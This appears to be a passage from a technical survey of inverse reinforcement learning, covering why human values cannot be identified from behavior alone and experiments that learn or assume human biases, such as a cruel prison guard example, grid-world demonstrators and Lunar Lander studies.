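The largest possible regret for a single night with the guard is 2, the difference between 1 and −1. A machine that assumes he is kind and arranges for bread loses nothing if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. A machine that decides by tossing a coin loses 1 on average whether or not he is kind, and no strategy has a smaller expected loss in the worst case.

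This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a large loss is likely. A machine that assigned kindness a much higher probability than cruelty could estimate that it would do well, but that probability could not have come from the guard's behavior. Everitt and colleagues respond to their result by assuming that some situations are free of corruption. For the guard, this would mean assuming that he chooses well on certain nights. Such an assumption has to be fairly strong, because they also prove that two natural designs for a learning machine can do almost as badly as possible even when at most two situations are corrupt.

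### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of a problem raised by David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In their version, behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". To apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of the behavior given each reward function:

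P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is a prior over planners, and without one the sum has no value.

The comparison with Hume only partly fits. What the guard wants seems to be a fact about him, and someone who concludes that he enjoys striking prisoners has not said that anyone ought to strike them. But the observer makes a normative judgment in calling the guard's temper an error, as Evans and colleagues did in treating the diner's undiscounted utilities as what she really wants.

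A second gap separates what the guard wants from what a machine should do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that IRL and related methods treat facts about human behavior as instructions for a machine, which it calls "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". Even proof that the guard is cruel would not show that a machine should help him.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

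When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This might help with the guard, since the theory that he always does the opposite of what he values seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million nines have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

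No pair that fits the guard can be much simpler than his policy, because a program that contains p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output π. The degenerate pairs need very little beyond the policy. A programmer can build them with a few basic operations: wrap the policy as a fixed rule, attach a reward of zero, turn the policy into the reward function R_π, attach the greedy planner, or reverse both signs. In most programming languages, the greedy planner is a short loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. A realistic simulation of a human guard would be enormous, and these operations would add a few lines to it.

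Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if converting any pair into a degenerate pair, or reversing its signs, lengthens the program by at most a small constant c. They prove that in a reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c of the program length of the simplest pair that fits the policy, and (−p, −R) is within c of the length of (p, R). For the guard, reversing the signs only swaps "choose the highest total" for "choose the lowest" and puts a minus sign in front of the rewards.

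These proofs depend on the choice of language. The complexities that two languages assign to the same pair differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages, but that program can be arbitrarily long. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs a huge program, and the results would not hold in it. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that c be "intuitively low enough". Such a language doesn't help in practice, because its designer must already know which pair is sensible.

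Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time penalizes R_π when it is paired with the greedy planner, which has to simulate the guard once for every action it compares. A planner that can read the reward function's source code avoids this penalty by finding the policy in the code and running it once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them for nights when the guard is alone and another for inspection nights.

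### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they argue for this only informally, and none of the above proves it. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions in a survey, so any particular decomposition seems to need information that the policy doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one.

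A critic can accept all the proofs and still reject the conjecture. A sensible account of the guard may be long, but it may not be longer than the shortest program that reproduces his behavior. If his brain contains something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program might work by simulating them. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The critic can add that the argument also seems to apply to physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws. In a degenerate version of this division, the universe starts empty and a single "law" lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

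The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists want to predict observations they have not yet made, and the guard's observer can already do that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. Two accounts of the guard can also make identical predictions, but a machine would do opposite things depending on which account it acted on.

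The critic's objection to the conjecture is stronger, since the conjecture remains unproved. But the problem of the sign-flipped pair does not depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, the sign-flipped pair would be about as simple. "Choose the highest total" and "choose the lowest total" are equally long instructions, so their length cannot show which pair is the original and which is a copy with a needless double negation.

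One assumption would rule out the mirror image: that people usually serve their own values better than the opposite ones. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but the guard's behavior doesn't imply it. Further assumptions would rule out the degenerate pairs, but close variants of those pairs would remain. Nobody knows how many assumptions it takes to arrive at a sensible pair.

### How people read one another

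Most people who heard about the guard would probably conclude that he is a cruel man who wants to keep his job. As Tan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, people routinely infer the goals of others, even from actions that fail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about the guard must share normative assumptions, such as beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. Their agreement is therefore consistent with the theorem. Tan and colleagues' program also needs such an assumption. It models a person as a planner of limited ability who searches for a plan, starts to act on it and then plans again.

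Shared assumptions can still be wrong. If people believe that everyone has a morally good true self, as Newman and colleagues suggest, they may see the guard as a kind man with a bad temper whether or not he is one. A machine trained on human judgments of what others want would probably pick up this tendency.

A machine also cannot find the right assumptions by getting better at prediction. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to mimicry, and a machine that perfectly imitated the guard would also strike the prisoner. To serve the guard's values better than he does, a machine needs to know which parts of his behavior to discard. A model of his errors identifies those parts, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or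 running a company.

### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behavior, so evidence about how the brain produces that behavior could in principle help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds three kings and two tens, and only a player with the other two tens can beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

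If Alice were a computer program, we could settle the question by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no variable names. Suppose a scanner shows that activity in one part of the guard's brain rises before each blow. The activity could be dread or the anticipation of pleasure. The scientist might check when else it occurs, for example before the guard eats or visits the dentist, but would then have to assume that he likes food and dislikes dentistry. Brain data can rule out pairs that behavior leaves open, but somebody still has to interpret the signals.

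### Whether there are true preferences to find

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the guard has a reward function that the observer cannot pin down. Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have one, as their example of Joe in the cafeteria illustrated. They argue that economists who reconstruct the preferences behind inconsistent choices picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become actions. Dividing a person into a reward function and a planner makes it easy to picture people the same way.

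Infante and colleagues object that nobody has given a psychological account of the inner agent. Economists who use the model use psychology to explain departures from rational choice, but treat rational choice itself as needing no explanation. Slow, deliberate thinking is one candidate for the inner agent, but it evolved later than the automatic processes it works with, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

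Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same decision, whether to go home with a mug or with money. The difference looks irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues contrast this with households that pay more than they need to for identical energy. Calling that a mistake is uncontroversial because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing, but there is no comparable standard for how much a student should value a mug.

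If they are right, there may be no answer to whether the guard is really the man who strikes or the man who shares his bread. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. This would also be a problem for the machines Russell proposes, which start out uncertain about human preferences. *The Specification Trap* distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one.

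Economists and philosophers still argue about this. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the reconstruction of preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns, roughly, whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. This answers the psychological objection, but several sets of preferences might fit together equally well, and someone would have to choose among them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. Two of them, that a person's welfare should not depend on context and that her own choices should determine it, conflict in the mug experiment because her choices vary with context. A standard that ignores context therefore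 has to overrule some of those choices.

### Extensions and ways around the theorem

Most recent papers extend the theorem or explore ways to avoid its conclusion. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers a machine that has an unlimited archive of someone's past. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but a different action is right in each. Since the machine has the same evidence in both, it chooses each action with the same probability in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many more records of the same kind it gets.

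Economic tests of whether people choose rationally usually assume that people's options are unrelated to their tastes. That assumption would fail if violent guards volunteered for unsupervised shifts. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that, without this assumption, any choice data fit some set of rational preferences. The data can therefore never show that people are irrational, though they still narrow down which preferences are possible.

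The theorem still applies if we run experiments on the guard, because a complete policy already includes the guard's response to every possible experiment. Biechy and colleagues can expose confirmation bias by making a person's favorite option fail repeatedly, but their test works because they compare only two types of people, one who perceives outcomes accurately and one with a specified bias, and assume that both otherwise learn in the same way.

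Someone who only needs predictions can avoid the problem of identifying values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions when its past behavior does not fully reveal its model of the world. Rawat and Rust likewise cite results showing that some predictions hold even when the data do not determine the rewards. A warden does not need a theory of the guard's values to predict whether he will strike again, but a machine meant to help the guard get what he wants does need one.

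*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and adds outside information. Its method learns how behavior relates to reward on tasks where the researchers already know the reward, then applies the result to tasks where the reward is unknown. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in both kinds of task. An observer could watch the guard play cards for money, assume he wants to win, and learn a good deal about how he plans. But his mistakes at cards might reveal little about whether he strikes the prisoner out of cruelty or because he loses his temper.

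## Simulated people with known faults: learning a bias and the cost of assuming the wrong one

Nobody can check what a machine infers about the prison guard, because there is no independent record of what he values. Researchers avoid this problem by simulating people. They write a reward function, combine it with a planner that has a known fault, and record what the simulated person does. They then give a learning program only the behavior and measure how far the reward function it infers is from the one they wrote.

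In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulated people to test whether a program could learn a person's biases from data, without anyone listing them by hand. In their motivating example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. A program that attributes her behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that belief might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

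### Five faulty planners

The simulated people of Shah and colleagues walk around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carry a reward or a penalty, and any move may slip sideways. Each of five demonstrators has a different fault:

- The naive discounter, like Alice, gives in to a smaller reward on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated discounter, like Beth, takes a detour around the smaller reward, even if the detour is more dangerous.
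- The overconfident walker thinks the likeliest result of a move is even likelier than it is, and so walks too close to penalties.
- The underconfident walker makes long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit.
- The myopic walker plans only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward without ever considering a larger one farther away.

Shah and colleagues added a sixth demonstrator with no fault, then made a noisy copy of all six that chooses by the noisy-rationality formula.

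### Two ways to learn a planner

To learn how a demonstrator plans, a program needs a planner it can adjust. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network built around a standard planning method. This method gives every square a value and updates all the values in rounds. In each round, a square's new value is its reward plus the average value of the squares that the best move may lead to. Information about a reward spreads outward with every round, and after enough rounds the walker can head for higher values.

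On a grid, each move leads only to neighboring squares, so a network can do the averaging with the same small calculation at every square. Training can adjust the weights in that calculation. It could, for example, make the network plan as if slips were rare, as the overconfident walker does.

Given the rewards, the program adjusts the network's weights until the network predicts the demonstrator's moves, which gives the program a planner. If it already has a planner, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards instead. If it learns both at once, it could settle on the sign-flipped pair, the problem identified by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on all similar grids, and added one further assumption for each of their two algorithms.

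The first algorithm assumes the program knows the rewards for some tasks. It learns the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The second uses no known rewards and instead assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to copy a simulated perfect planner, then uses the trained network to infer rewards for all 8,000 grids, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Starting from perfect planning is supposed to keep the algorithm away from the sign-flipped solution.

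### What learning gained and what the network lost

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner follow it and measuring the true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the average over all twelve demonstrators and the results for three of them.

| Planner used for inference | All twelve | No fault | Naive | Naive, with noise |
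|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Learned, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact value iteration, no bias | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

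On average, both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, but the second depended completely on starting near optimal. Without that start, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet it predicted behavior best. When Shah and colleagues kept the rewards and moved the walls, the version without that start predicted 72 percent of the faultless demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version with it. A program can thus get better at predicting a person while learning almost nothing about what the person values, as we would expect from the theorem.

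Shah and colleagues then measured how much performance they lost by using the network. They replaced it with exact value iteration and inferred the rewards of the faultless demonstrator, so that bias played no part. The exact planner reached 98.1 percent, compared with 86 to 89 percent for the learned planners. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

The paper's detailed results support this conclusion only for demonstrators who don't make random errors. For each of the five faults without noise, the exact planner did better than either algorithm, even though it wrongly assumed an unbiased demonstrator. With noise, its score fell to about 48 percent for the two discounters and 9 percent for the demonstrator whose only fault was noise, while the first algorithm scored above 90 percent on all three. Real people do make random errors, so the case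 for learning the planner was better than the paper's summary suggests.

The scoring also made wrong assumptions look less harmful than they are. A perfect planner only needs to find the best square and stay on it. As Shah and colleagues point out, a program that assumes the demonstrator is optimal can find that square as long as the demonstrator eventually gets there. The program can be badly wrong about the other six squares without lowering its score.

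Later work has largely eliminated the drop in performance caused by the approximate planner. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* has no built-in planner, yet it comes close to the maximum score on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues. This suggests that the drop came from the 2019 networks rather than from the idea of learning biases. Like the first algorithm, the method still needs tasks where someone knows the reward.

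### Changing one part of the Bellman equation

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided the approximate planner by giving the observer an exact model of how the simulated person plans. They could then ask how much an irrational person's behavior can reveal at most, and how much an observer loses by using the wrong model.

They started from the Bellman equation, which is the update rule in value iteration:

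V(s) = max over a of [sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A rational person uses this equation with the true probabilities. Chan and colleagues produced each irrationality by altering one part of the equation.

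| Part altered | Irrationality | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| max | Noisy rationality | Averages over actions, giving better ones more weight |
| P | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, so that for large n the likeliest outcome seems certain |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) |
| r | Prospect bias | Compresses large gains and losses, and weighs losses by a factor c |
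| The sum of r and later value | Extremal | Looks for the most intense moment instead of the highest total |
| γ | Myopia | Discounts too steeply, or ignores everything beyond h steps |
| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

### An optimist beside a hole

One test world is a small grid of slippery ice. A move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and two squares hold rewards worth between 0 and 4 to the walker. The observer tries to infer how much the walker values each of those two rewards.

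A simplified version shows the arithmetic. The walker has a hole on her left, a reward of 4 above her, a reward of 1 below her and safe ice on her right. Suppose the safe ice is worth 3 to her, because she can walk around from there to the larger reward, and leave out discounting. A rational walker compares

- up: 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 3 = 2.5
- right: 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.9

and steps right. If the two rewards trade places, she still steps right, so her step tells the observer nothing about which reward she prefers.

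An optimist multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With ω = 1, her estimate of the risk of slipping into the hole on the way up falls from one in ten to about one in ten million. Going up now seems to her to be worth 3.96 and going right 3.23, so she steps up. Swapping the rewards makes her step down. An observer who knows she is an optimist can therefore tell from a single step which reward she values more. The paper's optimist has ω = 3.16 and behaves the same way.

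An observer who thinks she is rational will misread the same step. With the other numbers unchanged, a rational walker would step up only if the reward above her were worth more than about 4.6. The observer will therefore tend to overestimate how much she values it, or conclude that she doesn't much mind falling into holes.

### Irrational people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues built 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and let an observer with a correct model of the simulated person's irrationality watch for up to 30 steps. For every irrationality except prospect bias, there was at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person, and optimism helped most.

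In a driving simulation, the observer also learned more from a driver who planned less far ahead. The driver wants to move into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer infers which of four weights she puts on keeping up her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges whatever the weight, so the observer gives the true weight a probability of about 25 percent, which is no better than guessing. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot, so the typical probability of the true weight rises to about 50 percent.

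Noise can help the observer for a similar reason. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between nothing and an option worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person takes the option every time, so her choices don't show how much it is worth to her. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, and the observer can infer the value from the rate, but only if they already know β.

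Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate tasks to robots. But the advantage of irrational demonstrations is an upper limit that assumes a correct model of the person. They also chose the most helpful setting of each irrationality, and many other settings made inference worse.

### When a wrong model is worse than a guess

Chan and colleagues let the observer assume noisy rationality while the simulated people had other faults. They scored the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer that learns nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.2. An observer that becomes confident in a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. In their tests, treating a systematically irrational person as noisily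 rational could give a worse score than ignoring her behavior.

A myopic walker who can plan only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the large one is out of range. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational would expect this only if the near reward were worth almost as much to her as the far one. The observer therefore concludes that she values them about equally, and becomes more confident of this with every trip.

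This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner did well despite ignoring bias. The results differ partly because Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine using the inferred rewards would do well on the same grid, while Chan and colleagues used a harder test, whether the observer had found the true reward function. In the driving simulation with the longest planning horizon, a standard method recovered weights with a similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the route planned from those weights scored 0.86, on a scale where 1 is the best possible route and 0 is driving straight ahead at a constant speed. Finding the true reward function matters if the machine will use what it learned somewhere new.

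In many of the tests, an observer that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong form of myopia was also better than ignoring myopia. This is encouraging for methods like that of Evans and colleagues, which include a bias among the possibilities and estimate its strength from the data.

### How accurate the model has to be

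If every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can, but that certain conditions rule this out.

The error in the model was measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the natural logarithm of an action's real probability divided by its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. If someone choosing between A and B picks A 73 percent of the time and the model predicts an even split, the divergence is 0.11. A perfect model has a divergence of 0.

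The first result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any observed actions and any limit on divergence, however small, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by no more than that limit in every situation and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet using the model to infer that person's reward gives a squared error more than half the largest possible.

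Suppose someone sets a dial to a position between 0 and 1. She prefers positions near 0 but wildly overvalues a very narrow band around 1. She rarely leaves the dial in that band, so a model that assumes she is noisily rational describes her behavior almost perfectly. But suppose the observer sees her act only once, and she leaves the dial at exactly 1. A noisily rational person would most likely do this if she preferred positions near 1, so an observer using the model wrongly infers that preference.

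Such a person is very contrived, because her bias has to sit exactly where the observer happens to look. Hong and colleagues' second result rules her out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If the condition holds with strength c for both the person and the model, then on average over possible data sets

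(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

so halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The average covers only situations the person actually gets into. The result also assumes that the correct model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside the ambiguities of the previous section.

Some ordinary behavior breaks the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a walker on a grid of nine squares whose best move is up when an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Seeing her go up is then evidence that the reward lies in either of two separate ranges, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

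They also derived limits for particular biases. For myopia, the divergence is at most a constant times the gap between the assumed and the real discount factor, but the constant can be very large. In a world with five actions and rewards of up to 3, assuming a discount factor of 0.98 for a person whose real one is 0.90 gives a limit of 1,200. That limit is too loose to be useful, since mistaking a 73 percent preference for indifference gives a divergence of only 0.11. Their simulations provide better evidence, showing that the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model of the person. This was true for false beliefs about how the world works, for myopia and for demonstrators who were still learning the task.

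Hong and colleagues then tested ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. An observer had to infer the reward, in this case the pad's position, which the researchers already knew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were near-perfect pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The estimates improved, with no sudden large errors, as the researchers moved the observer's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play toward a network trained to imitate them.

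This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer. Someone revising a theory of human choice doesn't know which changes would bring it closer to the truth. The observer also had to find only one number, and already knew that the player wanted to land.

### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model leave the conclusions intact when the observer has unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

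By the weaker standard, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. This holds even if the formula is quite wrong about how often she makes mistakes and which ones she makes. The proof also covers the converse, so among people who take every action at least occasionally, the assumption is safe only for those who most often do what is best for them. The commuter who takes the slower bus on 73 mornings out of 100 fails this condition, as does anyone whose systematic error makes a worse option her usual choice.

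By the stronger standard, the observer can be wrong only about β, which affects only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ng and Russell's older assumption that people choose perfectly tolerates no error by either standard.

Skalse and Abate were surprised to find that nearly all models are sensitive to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can choose a reward worth 5 now or another worth 5 one step later, and she multiplies the value of anything one step away by 0.9. With β = 1, she takes the immediate reward about 62 percent of the time. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is worth 5, but thinks she multiplies by 0.5, must infer that the later reward is worth 9 to explain how often she chooses it. A machine that used this figure with the correct discount factor would value waiting at 8.1 and make her wait every time, although she is better off taking the reward now. A similar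 problem arises if the observer is wrong about where actions lead.

This result is compatible with the limit that Hong and colleagues put on the damage from a wrong discount factor, because Skalse and Abate require exactly the same best policies. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. They also allow almost any reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data and the correct model identify just one. Skalse and Abate note that their negative result can disappear if the observer already knows that only one particular step can carry a reward. An observer who knows a lot about what a person might want can use a cruder model of how she chooses.

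### Errors that have nothing to do with bias

An observer can also misunderstand what a person can do, what she knows, or what she is working toward. Steinhardt and Evans described these problems in 2017, before most of the experiments and proofs above.

They begin with mistakes about actions. If the observer thinks a person could have done something when she could not, it may infer that she strongly dislikes doing it. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as an action. In one of their examples, someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that learns from video has to classify the blow before it can infer anything. If it treats the blow as a choice, it may conclude that the pilot values hitting people. This problem doesn't arise with simulated walkers, because the researchers define every action in advance.

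Not knowing how well a person remembers things can be just as misleading. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them may appear to have the goal of resetting passwords.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose a person does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 percent of the days. A model that includes her goal could in principle be right every day, but a few small errors in its account of the plan would make it less accurate than the wrong model. Choosing the model that predicts best would then select the wrong values. A shortcut to the goal would reveal the mistake, because the wrong model would predict that she continues the boring work.

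Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination, in which a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. When she finally does the work, the first model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started.

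Long-term plans are hard to see in records of real behavior. Internet companies have brief records of many people and longer records of some, but even the longer ones cover only what people do online. For example, a record may include what a student read but not the exam she was studying for.

Better records would not solve every case. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately under a wide range of conditions, but they argue that it could still be false. They also argue that people judge such cases using experience of addiction that is hard to write into a model.

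### Tests with people who have assigned goals

Researchers seldom know the true reward function of real people. Kim and colleagues, for example, could check their predictions of what pedestrians and drivers did, but not their account of what those people wanted. Some evidence suggests that modeling human faults matters in practice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites earlier research in which artificial agents trained without regard to human biases performed poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks.

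Two 2026 studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got around the missing answer by telling participants what to want, much as Hong and colleagues had done with the landing pad. The first, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), describes a person who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. With standard methods, the robot infers that she doesn't care about the laptop.

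Merker and colleagues replaced the single β with a separate one for each feature of the task:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(sum over features i of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't tell whether she neglected the feature or doesn't care about it. It can detect the problem because a feature she attends to varies little between demonstrations, while a neglected one varies a lot. It then reports which feature it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations.

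In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from both the laptop and people. The learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature a person had neglected. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned so far. These are small changes from a small study, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanations, not the robot's ability to detect neglect. Still, the results show that more data from the same person can make the inference worse when that person's attention is uneven.

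The second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot show pairs of movements and ask which was better. The robot first discarded what it had inferred from the demonstrations about the neglected features, so that its questions would focus on those features. In simulations, this improved the result by an average of 13 percent over a standard method after five questions. In a new study with 12 people, discarding the misleading evidence and telling people which feature to consider each improved the learned reward function, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier to answer when the robot explained them.

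When the simulations used explanations and one feature was neglected, the results improved over the first few questions and then declined, because answers about the laptop alone don't show how much its safety matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

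## People who lack information: learners and incomplete medical records

Someone who has just joined a film service doesn't yet know what she likes. She tries a musical, a western and a documentary, and after a few weeks she settles on thrillers. An observer who took her early choices as evidence of her tastes would misjudge them, even though those choices were neither biased nor careless. In hospital records, by contrast, the doctor often knew something that the observer doesn't, so a sensible treatment looks like a mistake.

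Evans and colleagues allowed for a diner who was wrong about which shops were open. The film viewer is instead wrong about her own tastes, though she becomes less wrong over time.

### Two kinds of learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a viewer. Each evening she picks a genre and finds out how much she enjoys it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer sees only her picks and has to estimate how much she values each genre. This requires an assumption about how she learns, and the paper considers two.

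A viewer's regret after T evenings is the enjoyment she would have had from watching her best genre every time, minus the enjoyment she actually had. She is a no-regret learner if her regret is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so that her average regret per evening shrinks toward zero. If f(T) is the square root of T, for example, her regret is at most 10 over the first 100 evenings, or 0.1 per evening, and at most 100 over the first 10,000, or 0.01 per evening.

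The other learner converges to noisy rationality. She applies the noisy-rationality formula to her current estimates of how much she likes each genre. These estimates approach the truth in the sense that their total error over the evenings also grows more slowly than T. But β stays fixed, so even when she knows her tastes perfectly, she sometimes watches a comedy when she would have preferred a thriller. Her average loss therefore doesn't usually disappear.

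### Copying the last choice

An observer of a no-regret learner can simply assume that the learner most likes whatever she watched last. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.6 and musicals 0.2, and she watches a musical, then a comedy, then only thrillers. Her regret is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. On the first evening the observer has no information and guesses musicals, which loses 0.8. After that the observer repeats her choices one evening late, and so repeats her losses of 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 2.0. In general, the first guess loses at most 1 and the copied choices lose no more than her own regret, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is the bound on her regret over T evenings.

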